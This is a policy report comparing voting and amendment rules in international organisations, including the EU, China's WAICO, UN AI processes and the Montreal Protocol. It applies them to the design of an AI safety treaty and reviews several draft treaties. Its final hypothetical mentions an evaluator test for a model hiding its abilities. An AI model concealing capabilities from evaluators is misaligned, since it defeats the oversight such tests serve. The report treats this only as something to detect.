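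A better test is to compare decisions within the EU, where the courts and the market are the same. Tax laws still require unanimity. In 2018 the Commission proposed a common tax on the revenues of large digital companies. Most governments were prepared to accept some version of it, but Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland opposed it, and ministers gave up in March 2019. These four states have about 6% of the EU's population, far short of a blocking minority under the rule used for the AI Act. The comparison is imperfect because tax is more sensitive than product safety, but it suggests that the voting rule has an effect of its own.

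Outvoted governments do not always comply in the EU, either. In September 2015 the Council voted to distribute asylum seekers among member states, over the objections of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary took none, and the Court of Justice ruled against it in 2020, after the scheme had expired. Maggi and Morelli's model would predict this kind of failure, since the stakes were high for the losers. The AI Act avoided it because the three reluctant governments had won enough concessions to vote in favour.

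The effect of the voting rule is also hard to separate from that of the integration around it. Member states accepted majority voting on market rules in the 1980s, after three decades of trading with each other under a common court. Majority voting then helped them pass the laws that deepened the market. A new AI body could easily copy the 55% and 65% thresholds, but its members would have much less reason to obey a vote they had lost.

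The voting rule probably explains a moderate part of the difference in strictness between the two texts, mainly through its effect on the bargaining in late 2023. It explains little of the difference in enforcement. The convention's wider membership depended on states being free to stay out, and its negotiators accepted weaker terms to get it.

The choice of decision rule matters most for updating, because the Council of Europe could have chosen differently. Members of its 1979 wildlife convention can change the lists of protected species by a two-thirds vote, and a change takes effect after three months unless a third of them object. They used this procedure in December 2024 to lower the protection of wolves, and the change was in force by March 2025. The drafters of the AI convention had this precedent within their own organisation but wrote no technical annex to which the procedure could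 apply.

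## Rules chosen by new AI bodies: WAICO and the United Nations processes

Any party to the Council of Europe's AI convention can veto an amendment. By contrast, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026, lets two thirds of those voting decide if its members cannot reach consensus. It is less certain that any of these decisions can bind governments.

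### A new organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at an AI conference in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states including China signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists eight more that soon followed, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. By 9 November the ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

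The WAICO agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, in a decision published by Beijing Daily as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first to ratify, so WAICO still needed two more countries before it could legally begin work.

China is the only frontier state among WAICO's signatories. Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan have signed, but the United States, Britain, Japan, India and every EU country have not. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the first 37 signatories have nearly half the world's population, though adding up national figures gives closer to 40%. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping presents WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South.

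According to an article-by-article analysis by the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras, the WAICO agreement covers only civilian AI. WAICO is to train people, encourage open-source development, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and coordinate members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Addressing the risks of AI is one of its four purposes, but in its summary of WAICO's priorities, SESEC puts capacity building first and mentions no tests for developers.

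### Counting the votes

WAICO has a secretariat and a Council, and the Council takes the decisions. Under Article 7 of the agreement, at least two thirds of all members must attend a plenary session of the Council. The members present must first exhaust every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a draft decision passes with the votes of two thirds of the members "present and voting", which normally excludes those who abstain.

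If the 29 original signatories were the only members, the quorum would be 20, since two thirds of 29 is 19.3. If all 20 voted, 14 would have to agree, since two thirds of 20 is 13.3. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is only 65% of 20 but would be enough if one member abstained.

Magliveras also worries about the period just after the agreement enters into force, when WAICO may have only three members. Two would then make a quorum, and Magliveras says one vote in favour could carry a decision. This is true only if the other member abstains, because if both vote, both must vote in favour.

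| Members | Present | Abstaining | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| 29 | 20 | 1 | 13 |
| 29 | 29 | 0 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 0 | 18 |
| 38 | 38 | 0 | 26 |

China therefore could not pass a decision in a three-member Council if both other members voted against it, or if only one other member was present and voted against it. But it could outvote one member with the help of the other. The bigger weakness of such a small WAICO is that it would have almost no members to follow its decisions.

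In a larger WAICO, fewer than half of the members can decide for the rest. At a session that barely meets the quorum, 14 votes are enough to pass a decision if WAICO has 29 members (48%), and 18 are enough if it has 38 (47%). But with 38 members, any 13 can block a decision at a fully attended session by voting against it, or prevent the session from taking any decision by staying away.

The agreement gives no extra votes to countries with large AI industries, but there may be other sources of influence. China hosts the headquarters, and the Council may accept money from companies, individuals and other governments besides members' dues, provided that the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A poor member that relies on WAICO for training or equipment may hesitate to vote against the country that supplies most of it.

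### What the Council can decide

A majority can settle some matters inside any organisation, such as its budget, its working groups and the admission of new members, but this does not mean that WAICO's majority can oblige a member to regulate its AI developers. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, but cites no article that gives the Council this power. The functions that Magliveras lists from Article 3 are to align, coordinate, promote and share. A power to impose rules on members would probably be stated explicitly, especially in an organisation that, as SESEC notes, stresses respect for national sovereignty.

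The Montreal Protocol also allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. Adjustments adopted this way can bind outvoted governments because the treaty already commits them to control a list of chemicals. WAICO's members have copied most of the voting procedure, but they don't seem to have agreed on a similar list of duties that a vote could tighten.

They could try to add one later. By default, the general law of treaties requires governments to accept amendments explicitly. If that default applied to WAICO, two thirds of the Council could vote for stronger powers and still have to wait for each government to accept them.

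Voluntary standards from WAICO could nevertheless have some effect. The narrow Codex votes on meat had little effect on countries that already had their own rules, but they gave importers without a policy something to follow. Many WAICO members have no AI policy of their own, and SESEC asks whether the organisation will lead to genuine pluralism or to the de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards. The second outcome could happen without a contested vote. If WAICO helps a government buy Chinese systems and trains the officials who run them, Chinese technical standards will probably come with the systems.

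### The UN's panel and Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created a scientific panel to assess AI and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to discuss it, but neither can make rules.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General chooses candidates after an open call, with at most two from any one country, and the General Assembly appoints them. The Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against them and argued that the UN was overreaching. If the Assembly had needed consensus, the United States, which has the leading AI developers, could have blocked the panel. But it had little to lose from being outvoted, because the panel cannot require the United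 States or its companies to do anything, including share data.

The panel publishes an annual report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The report must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The experts write the report, and governments do not have to approve its wording.

In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists write the full reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. At a session in Berlin in April 2014, governments removed figures that showed emissions for countries grouped by income, because some feared the effect on climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which is much longer and has fewer readers. However, a government that has approved a summary can hardly dismiss it later as merely the scientists' opinion. The AI panel is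 freer than the IPCC to report an unwelcome finding, but governments can also ignore its findings more easily.

Researchers at Oxford have proposed that a two-thirds vote should be enough to approve the panel's reports. If the experts themselves vote, that means 27 of the 40, so neither a lone holdout nor a group of up to 13 could block or weaken a finding. Holdouts are a real danger because experts disagree sharply about AI risk. The threshold could also hide that disagreement, so readers would need to know whether a finding passed by 27 votes to 13 or had the support of all 40. Even unanimous approval would not make the report legally binding.

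The Dialogue does not vote on rules either. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups meet for up to two days, and two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. Delegates do not negotiate its text, so the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, could not produce a standard. The co-chairs of the second session, in New York in 2027, have the slightly harder task of consulting governments and looking for "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI. Any government that opposes a priority can then say that there is no common understanding on it.

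Magliveras concludes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and sees this as an opportunity for WAICO, whose tasks include promoting convergence with the UN process. WAICO's 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the UN's members, which is too few to pass a resolution. But if they agreed on a position beforehand, they would have some influence in a meeting that works through consultation.

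### The Paris Call

Governments and companies can also avoid voting by signing a text that commits only the signatories. France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies did this on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

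The signatories promise to warn each other of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". A company that reads that phrase narrowly can keep its promise and allow very little testing. The signatories set no deadlines and no shared limit on how much risk is acceptable. The text is weak even though no reluctant government could veto it, since anyone who disliked it could stay away.

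The Paris Call has one advantage over a treaty among the same six countries. It directly reaches two of the leading American developers, although their government is not taking part. They can act on it without waiting for a legislature. But they can also stop whenever they like, and a company that finds the promise expensive must compete with others that never made it.

Membership might grow. France launched a similar Paris Call on cybersecurity in 2018, and the United States joined three years later, after a change of president. But the Paris Call is a set of voluntary principles, so this is weak evidence that the United States would later accept obligations.

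### Changing one thing at a time

WAICO's two-thirds rule has little effect on its members' legal duties towards AI safety. If WAICO required unanimity, it would have a harder time agreeing on a work plan, but those duties would be almost the same. The rule is therefore probably not a sign that China wants a stronger body than the western governments that usually insist on consensus. Similarly, if participants in the Dialogue could adopt conclusions by majority, the conclusions would have sharper wording but no more legal force.

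Suppose instead that WAICO keeps its rule and gains the power to bind, and that all 38 signatories ratify. Twenty-six of them could then impose strict tests on the most capable models even if China objected. But the tests would apply to leading developers only in China, which could leave on one year's notice under Article 17. If China supported the tests, they would pass easily and might do some good, but American developers would carry on as before. In either case, the outcome would depend on China's decision and on which countries had not joined, and hardly at all on whether the threshold was 26 votes or 38.

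Adding the United States would fix the membership problem, but 26 of the 39 members could still pass a rule, so the two frontier states could be outvoted, even together, by countries with no developers to regulate. Neither would be likely to give WAICO binding powers under that rule. Industrial countries refused to negotiate under simple majority voting in the law of the sea talks for the same reason. The voting rule may therefore have its largest effect before any vote, by influencing how much power governments are prepared to hand over. Bodies that can pass decisions easily often have weak mandates, as the General Assembly does.

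### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Four months earlier in Shanghai, he had welcomed WAICO and, according to Xinhua, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

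A Secretary-General can ask governments to negotiate but cannot require them to. The choice of forum would largely determine how strong a framework could be. The General Assembly could recommend a framework by majority vote within a year, or it could open treaty talks, which would probably take longer.

The Security Council can bind every UN member with a single decision. For example, resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council is the only UN body that could impose an AI rule on the frontier AI states, the United States and China, but both are permanent members and can veto one. If they agreed on a rule, and Russia, Britain and France did not object, the Council could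 quickly make it binding on all UN members. The permanent members accepted resolution 1540 partly because it restricted others' access to weapons without limiting their own arsenals, whereas limits on frontier AI would fall first on companies in the United States and China.

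## Comparing the cases, with data on many organisations

The table compares thirteen of the procedures covered so far. The fourth column gives the time from the adoption of a change to the day it takes effect, so it leaves out drafting, which often takes longer.

| Procedure | Adoption | What makes a change bind | Time from adoption to force | Opt-out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional weapons (CCW) | Consensus | Explicit acceptance | Depends on ratifications | Yes, by not joining a protocol | No binding text on autonomous weapons after 13 years |
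| Landmine ban | Two thirds | Explicit acceptance | About 17 months | Yes, by staying out | Strict, but without the main military powers |
| OSCE | Consensus, or consensus minus one after gross violations | Nothing; commitments are political | At once | Not needed | One suspension; Vienna Document unchanged since 2011 |
| Shipping safety (SOLAS) | Two thirds of those voting | Tacit acceptance | Usually 18–24 months | Yes, by objecting in time | More than 50 amendments |
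| Aviation (ICAO) | Two thirds of the Council | Silence; a state must report differences | Three months or more | Yes, at any time | Thousands of standards, unevenly applied |
| Health regulations | Simple majority, in practice consensus | Silence; a state must reject in time | About 16 months | Yes, within 10 months | Few updates, weak enforcement |
| Ozone adjustments | Two thirds plus a double majority, in practice consensus | Adoption itself | 8–10 months | No | Seven rounds, nearly all stricter |
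| Ozone amendments | Two thirds | Explicit acceptance | About two years, then state by state | Yes, by not ratifying | New chemicals covered, with gaps in membership |
| Food standards (Codex) | Simple majority if consensus fails | Nothing, though trade law gives them weight | At once | Not needed | Precise limits that outvoted markets ignore |
| ISO and IEC | Two thirds in favour, at most a quarter against | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to them | On publication | Not needed | An AI management standard with no limits on capabilities |
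| EU AI Act | Double majority | Adoption itself | 3–6 months for delegated acts | No | Strict duties, some of them postponed |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Two thirds | Explicit acceptance | Amendments wait for every party | Yes, for most private companies | Broad principles, not in force by late October 2026 |
| WAICO | Two thirds if consensus fails | No clear power to bind | Unknown | Unknown | No standards yet |

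A majority can adopt a text under eleven of the thirteen procedures, so a low threshold for adoption is a poor guide to the result. The four procedures for shipping safety, aviation, ozone adjustments and EU law have given their members binding standards and a quick way to update them. A government that does nothing ends up bound under all four, but not under most of the others.

The four cases also have other things in common. Members work within a treaty that has already settled the subject, so they mostly argue about details such as a date or a technical limit. Permanent staff and expert committees keep producing drafts. A state that falls behind may lose access to foreign ports, airports, chemicals or consumers. Because the four cases share so many features, comparing them can't show which feature was responsible for the results.

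Several cases do not fit the pattern. The health regulations also bind governments that do not object, yet members have amended them only three times since 2005. The CCW parties banned blinding lasers by consensus. The carbon price for shipping stalled under almost the same procedure that governments have used to adopt dozens of safety amendments.

### Voting rules and the number of decisions

Political scientists have looked for such patterns in larger samples. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) followed the main decision-making bodies of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011 in *Decision-making in international organizations*. They counted every kind of decision, from declarations to directives. The EU adopts several hundred a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen, so the researchers compared each body with its own past. One index compares a year's output with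 the previous three years, and another compares it with the average of all earlier years.

Their measure of voting rules, pooling, rises as it becomes harder for one state to block a decision. An increase in pooling from the lower quartile (0.12) to the upper quartile (0.37) is associated with an increase of 0.14 on the long-term index. They built the index on logarithms, so this does not mean 14% more decisions.

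Their example is the 2009 Lisbon Treaty, which raised the EU's score from 0.22 to 0.27. They report a predicted gain of 0.05 and an actual gain of 0.04 from 2010 to 2011, or about 120 decisions. The average effect above would imply a gain closer to 0.03. Either way, one year in one organisation is weak evidence, particularly since the same treaty gave the European Parliament more power.

They find no general short-term effect. Extending majority voting is associated with more decisions the following year only in bodies that already vote a good deal. Their coefficients (−2.351 for the change, and 6.462 for the change multiplied by the existing score) put the turning point at a score of about 0.36, close to where the top quarter of the sample begins. Below that, output tends to fall at first, as it did in the Arab Maghreb Union after a 1991 reform. Governments used to consensus may need time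 to learn how to use a vote, though the data are not enough to confirm this.

The long-term result is also somewhat fragile. It loses statistical significance when Sommerer and colleagues drop their controls for events that affected all organisations in the same year, or when they compare organisations with one another. They also find no clear gain from majority voting in bodies that delegate nothing to independent institutions such as secretariats and courts. That finding would fit the difference in pace between ICAO and the World Health Assembly.

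More than two thirds of the reforms in the data changed at least two of three things at once: voting rules, delegation, and access for outside groups such as companies and campaigners. Over half changed all three. The combination seems to matter, because wider access for outsiders goes with lower output where members keep their vetoes (−0.17 on the long-term index) and with higher output where they vote most (+0.24). The proposed explanation is that a single state with a veto can block whatever the outsiders contribute.

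### Amendment rules and amendments

A count of all decisions mixes binding rules with routine declarations. Research on treaty amendments is more relevant to how agreements are updated. *Treaty amendment procedures* covers 691 environmental agreements, 335 of which contain at least one amendment procedure. It sorts the 491 procedures in those 335 agreements into four types, which the table describes in this report's terms.

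| Procedure | Share of procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | – | 6 | 0.10 |
| Every party must consent | About a third | 8 | 0.87 |
| Unanimous adoption, then opt-out | 20% | 13 | 0.62 |
| Majority adoption, then opt-out | 39% | 38 | 2.75 |
| Majority adoption, and outvoted states must comply or leave | 6% | 30 | 1.40 |

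Members have amended treaties with majority adoption and an opt-out about three times as often as treaties that require everyone's consent. Age doesn't explain the gap, because the median date for every type is 1993 or 1994. But the treaties differ in size and in what members can amend. About 45% of the procedures with majority adoption and an opt-out apply only to annexes, compared with 25% of the rest. Adding one species to a list counts as an amendment, just as rewriting a central duty does.

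Easier procedures do not always lead to more amendments, either. Unanimous adoption with an opt-out is easier than a requirement that everyone consent, but it is associated with slightly fewer amendments. Only 16 of the procedures could bind an outvoted state that chooses to remain a member, and most of these concern minor matters. Three treaties go further, including the one that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, but the data contain no amendment to any of them. The ozone adjustments are therefore a rare design, and governments that adopt a similar one may never use it.

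Opt-outs also leave members under different rules. A treaty with six members has 15 pairs of states. If two members opt out of an amendment, only 6 of those pairs consist of states that have both accepted the new text. By the same arithmetic, the Kigali Amendment covers 89% of the ozone treaty's parties but only 79% of the pairs. This matters most for duties that states owe each other, such as limits on trade.

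*Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) controls for more of the differences between treaties. It covers 371 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. Members had changed 38% of them at least once. Treaties with a clause on amendments or additions were amended at about five times the rate of treaties without one, after controls for subject, membership and how far the parties' preferences diverged.

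Keener governments might write more such clauses. They would presumably also add more protocols, which are separate agreements under the main treaty, but the clauses made no detectable difference to how often members did so. This is some evidence that keenness doesn't explain the result, although members who can amend a treaty may also need fewer protocols.

The fivefold difference reflects having a clause of any kind, whether it requires a majority or unanimity. Laurens and colleagues included majority and consensus provisions only in a supplementary check. They measured how demanding each treaty was by counting restrictions of eight kinds on activities such as trade, production and emissions. Each additional restriction was associated with a rate of change about a quarter higher. There is therefore no sign that members change strict treaties less often, but the association is no longer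 statistically significant when amendments and protocols are analysed separately.

Trade restrictions, rather than decision rules, may explain some of the successes, including the ozone treaty's. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* finds that, among 647 agreements, those that restrict trade have more amendments and attract more new members. It argues that restrictions strengthen companies that sell cleaner products, which then lobby for stricter rules, while companies in non-member countries press their governments to join.

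### Whether the problem improves

*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) examines results rather than amendments. It compares two databases of regimes, meaning sets of international rules for a particular problem. One covers 14 regimes and the other 23, and both rely on experts to judge how much difference the rules made.

In the larger database, members often reached their goals even where they needed consensus or unanimity. The regime itself contributed at least modestly to this in 35% to 75% of cases, depending on the decision rule. Where members decided by consensus and the problem had improved considerably, the experts judged the regime's influence very strong in 26% of cases and significant in another 44%.

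This is fairly good evidence that consensus does not make an agreement useless, but weaker evidence that consensus does as well as voting. Members who need everyone's agreement may set goals that are easy to reach, and the last two percentages leave out cases where the problem did not improve.

The nature of the problem seems to matter at least as much. In the smaller database, the probability of a major improvement in behaviour was about 95% when a capable institution dealt with a well-understood problem on which members' interests did not clash badly, and about 11% when a weak institution dealt with a poorly understood problem on which interests clashed sharply.

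### Who agrees to be outvoted

Governments choose a voting rule with some idea of what they will vote on. Blake and Payton (2015) collected the founding rules of 266 organisations. Sommerer and colleagues report that 44% of the organisations in this dataset had majority voting, 35% required unanimity or consensus, and 18% used weighted votes.

An international organisation's voting rule varies with its subject and its number of founding members. Blake and Payton estimate that dealing with international security raises the probability of a unanimity rule by 48 percentage points. For banks and funds, which need large contributors, the probability of weighted voting rises by 76 points. The chance of unanimity is about one in two with five founding members, about one in four with fifteen, and close to zero above forty. These figures describe the rule for ordinary business in each organisation's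 highest body at its founding, so they leave out later reforms and special procedures for technical annexes.

Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, followed 40 organisations from 1950 to 2019. They found that organisations with more democratic members tended to make more use of majority voting if their purpose was open-ended, but found no relationship in those with one specific task. Their explanation is that autocratic leaders fear an organisation whose work could spread into areas that threaten their hold on power, and a narrow task limits that danger.

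This kind of selection can make a voting rule appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that bodies dealing with easy subjects adopt ten decisions a year and bodies dealing with hard subjects adopt two, whatever their voting rule. If 80% of majority-voting bodies but only 20% of unanimity bodies deal with easy subjects, the majority-voting bodies will average 8.4 decisions a year and the unanimity bodies 3.6. The gap would be due entirely to the difference in subjects.

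Sommerer and colleagues compare each organisation with its own past, which removes differences between organisations that stay the same over time, such as one always dealing with an easier subject. It doesn't remove the effects of whatever prompted a reform. European governments extended majority voting in the 1980s because they wanted a single market, and that wish would probably have produced more laws under the old rule too. A regression estimate of the voting rule's effect could easily include some of the effect of that wish.

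The UN climate talks are a clear case of selection in the other direction. Dialogue Earth recounts how a group of oil-producing countries kept the voting rules in brackets, meaning not agreed, in 1991. The rules are still in brackets today. Many participants blame slow progress on the resulting need for consensus. But the governments that prevented voting also had reasons to resist cuts in emissions, so some of the delay would have remained under majority rule. Petri and Karlas (2025), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny*, think a move to majority voting is unlikely, since it would itself need consensus.

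### Written rules and actual practice

Many bodies that can vote rarely do so, as at the WTO and under the Montreal Protocol. Dialogue Earth describes the same practice in environmental treaties on chemicals, biodiversity and the high seas, where members reserve voting for deadlocks. Such a body will appear as majoritarian in a dataset that records the written rule, even if every member has a veto in practice.

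This could distort the results in either direction. If the written rule makes no difference in these bodies, including them hides part of the effect of real voting. But an unused rule may still influence bargaining. Blake and Payton point out that consensus at the IMF usually means the supporters have enough votes to win. At the Inter-American Development Bank, sponsors have withdrawn loan proposals when they lacked the votes. To separate the two possibilities, researchers would need to know how governments expected a vote to go, and minutes rarely record that.

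The number of decisions also doesn't measure how strict they are, and it depends on what counts as a decision. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* counts 19 amendments to the Montreal Protocol between 1990 and 2018, whereas the parties adopted five formal amendments and seven rounds of adjustments. The paper's count may be higher because one round can change several annexes. The same paper counts 70 amendments to the 1946 whaling convention. For much of the convention's first three decades, the members regularly updated catch limits that were too high to protect the whales. In 1982 they adopted a single amendment that set commercial catches to zero, yet the earlier period looks far more productive by number of decisions.

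### The same governments under different procedures

The most convincing comparisons hold the subject and the governments fixed while the procedure changes. SOLAS comes closest, because its subject stayed the same and the governments were largely the same. None of its amendments took effect under explicit acceptance, while dozens have done so under tacit acceptance. Shipping changed in other ways over those decades, but those changes hardly account for so large a difference.

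The adjustment and the amendment to the ozone treaty were both adopted in London in June 1990, so comparing them avoids the problem of time. But some governments may have been slow to ratify the amendment because they objected to the chemicals it added, so the procedure probably accounts for most, but not all, of the gap between the two texts.

Both comparisons concern what happens after adoption. Evidence on the voting threshold for adoption is weaker. The EU agreed on its standard for small cars only after the change to majority voting, but public concern about pollution was growing at the same time. EU tax law and the AI Act involve the same institutions but different subjects.

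Two treaties on dangerous chemicals, the Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions, share a secretariat and most of their members and hold their conferences together, but they have different rules for adding chemicals. The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts chemicals, and three quarters of the parties voting can add one if consensus fails. The Rotterdam Convention only requires exporters to obtain an importing country's informed consent, but additions to its list need consensus. A few governments have used that rule since 2006 to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list, although listing would not ban it.

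The survey on amendment procedures records that the Stockholm parties had by then added twenty substances to their original twelve, but that India had accepted only eight of the additions, China eleven and Australia none. The parties can therefore agree on more additions partly because reluctant states know they can opt out of them. The comparison supports combining a lower voting threshold with an opt-out, but it doesn't show what the lower threshold would have achieved alone.

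## Choosing decision rules for an AI safety agreement

Opt-outs work reasonably well for chemicals, because a ban helps the countries that accept it even if a few others do not. An AI agreement would lose much of its value if a frontier state opted out, so its drafters have to decide which countries can opt out of a change as well as which can block one. Most drafters have paid more attention to what a new body should do than to how it should make decisions. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority voting as an open question.

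### A draft treaty that two states control

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote one of the most detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which at least fifty models had passed by mid-2025, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus.

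| Decision | Who takes it | If the Council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the main text | The Council, by consensus | The text stays as it is |
| Routine changes to thresholds and definitions | A technical body, subject to any Council member's veto | Unclear |
| Urgent changes to thresholds, chip limits or the boundaries of banned research | The head of the technical body, with immediate effect | The change lapses after 30 days |
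| Inspecting a suspected secret site | The Council, by consensus | No inspection takes place |

The second row is unclear because one article has the technical body "propose" changes, while others let it make changes unless a Council member objects. A final treaty would have to settle which rule applies. If silence counts as consent, a distracted government cannot hold up a routine revision, as it could under the old shipping rules.

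Scher and colleagues defend consensus on amendments as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. But consensus protects these limits less than it would protect most standards. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If the limit stays at 10^24 operations for two years, developers can then train models that would have needed 9 × 10^24 operations at the start. Deadlock over amendments therefore loosens the limit in effect. The draft agreement would ban research into better algorithms, which should slow this erosion if governments can enforce the ban.

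Members outside the Council would have little say. They could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and its own amendments would take effect as soon as Council members agreed. A state that disliked an amendment could leave on twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

The inspection rule is harder to defend because it would let the United States and China each veto an inspection on their own territory. The draft models its inspections of suspected sites on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Inspectors would already be present at declared training sites, so a veto would do the most damage at undeclared ones.

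### How often, and by whom

Other proposals give more detail on how often to revise a threshold than on the vote. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of them and proposes a new treaty. Under that treaty, developers above a computing threshold would face compulsory audits, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause their work. The thresholds in the drafts it reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One draft would have governments meet at least once a year to review the figure, while other researchers suggest revising it every couple of months. At a threefold yearly rate, a fixed threshold falls behind by a factor of 1.2 in two months and 3 in a year.

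*Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) draws on ICAO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It recommends a framework treaty with later protocols. It also recommends separate bodies, including one to evaluate frontier models, each with its own voting rules. The paper attributes ICAO's success to the duty of governments to report where their rules differ from ICAO standards, which exposes them to the judgement of their peers. But many governments never reported these differences, so access to foreign airports probably contributed more to ICAO's success.

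The IAEA's board has 35 members. According to Forethought, thirteen seats are for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the board makes most decisions by simple majority. Scher and colleagues present their Executive Council as modeled on this board, but a council of two states with vetoes is nearly its opposite. Governments can tolerate majority voting at the IAEA partly because the board cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

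### Votes in proportion to stakes

Weighted voting gives frontier states influence without an explicit veto. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends following the example of Intelsat, which built a global satellite network from 1964. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The report argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because AGI will probably be used mainly for commerce.

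Under Intelsat's first agreement, each member's votes depended on its telephone traffic, and the United States always had more than half. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed either unanimity or American support plus another 12.5% of the votes, which had to include some from Europe. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share required fell to 8.5% after sixty days. The United States could get that without any European country, so Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the country used the system.

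Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, adapts this for a joint AGI project led by the United States. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founding members would hold 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, and major ones would need two thirds. Members would need the project's permission to train models using more than 10^27 operations. The project could change that threshold. The draft does not list this change among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently make it alone.

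Even the two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but could not vote. If they bought 22% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 votes out of 78, exactly two thirds. The proposal's summary includes a condition that would prevent this, the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty text omits it.

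### Twelve states and a technical annex

Suppose twelve states have ratified a treaty whose main text requires developers to test their most capable models before release. A technical annex sets the computing threshold at 10^26 operations and lists the tests. The states revise the annex every six months. Two of them, A and B, are frontier states.

One proposal tightens the annex by lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 and adding a test of whether a model can hide its abilities from evaluators. Eleven states support it, and B objects. A separate proposal loosens the annex by doubling the original threshold and dropping an expensive test. A, B and six other states support it, and four object.

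Experts circulate each draft two months before the meeting. Under the first three rules below, a change takes effect one month after adoption. The double majority requires eight of the twelve states, including both frontier states. Under tacit acceptance, eight states can adopt a change. It enters into force six months later unless five states object, and any state that objects is exempt from it.

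| Rule | Tightening | Loosening | From draft to force | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Fails | Fails | 3 months | Any state |
| Consensus minus one | Passes and binds B | Fails | 3 months | Any two states |
| Double majority | Fails | Passes | 3 months | A, B or any five states |
| Tacit acceptance | Passes, with B exempt | Passes, with up to four states exempt | 8 months | Any five states |

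Any state can leave on twelve months' notice under all four rules, but only tacit acceptance lets it refuse one change and stay.

In theory, consensus minus one gives the safest result. But if B gave notice of withdrawal on the day it lost the vote, the new rule would cover its developers for only eleven months, even if B complied until it left. The OSCE's members have used their version of this rule only against a weak state with few allies.

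A and B would be most likely to accept the double majority, but it does worst here because it blocks the stricter annex and lets the looser one through. Together, the frontier states need only six of the other ten states to weaken the standard, and those six might agree because they want cheaper or earlier access to new models.

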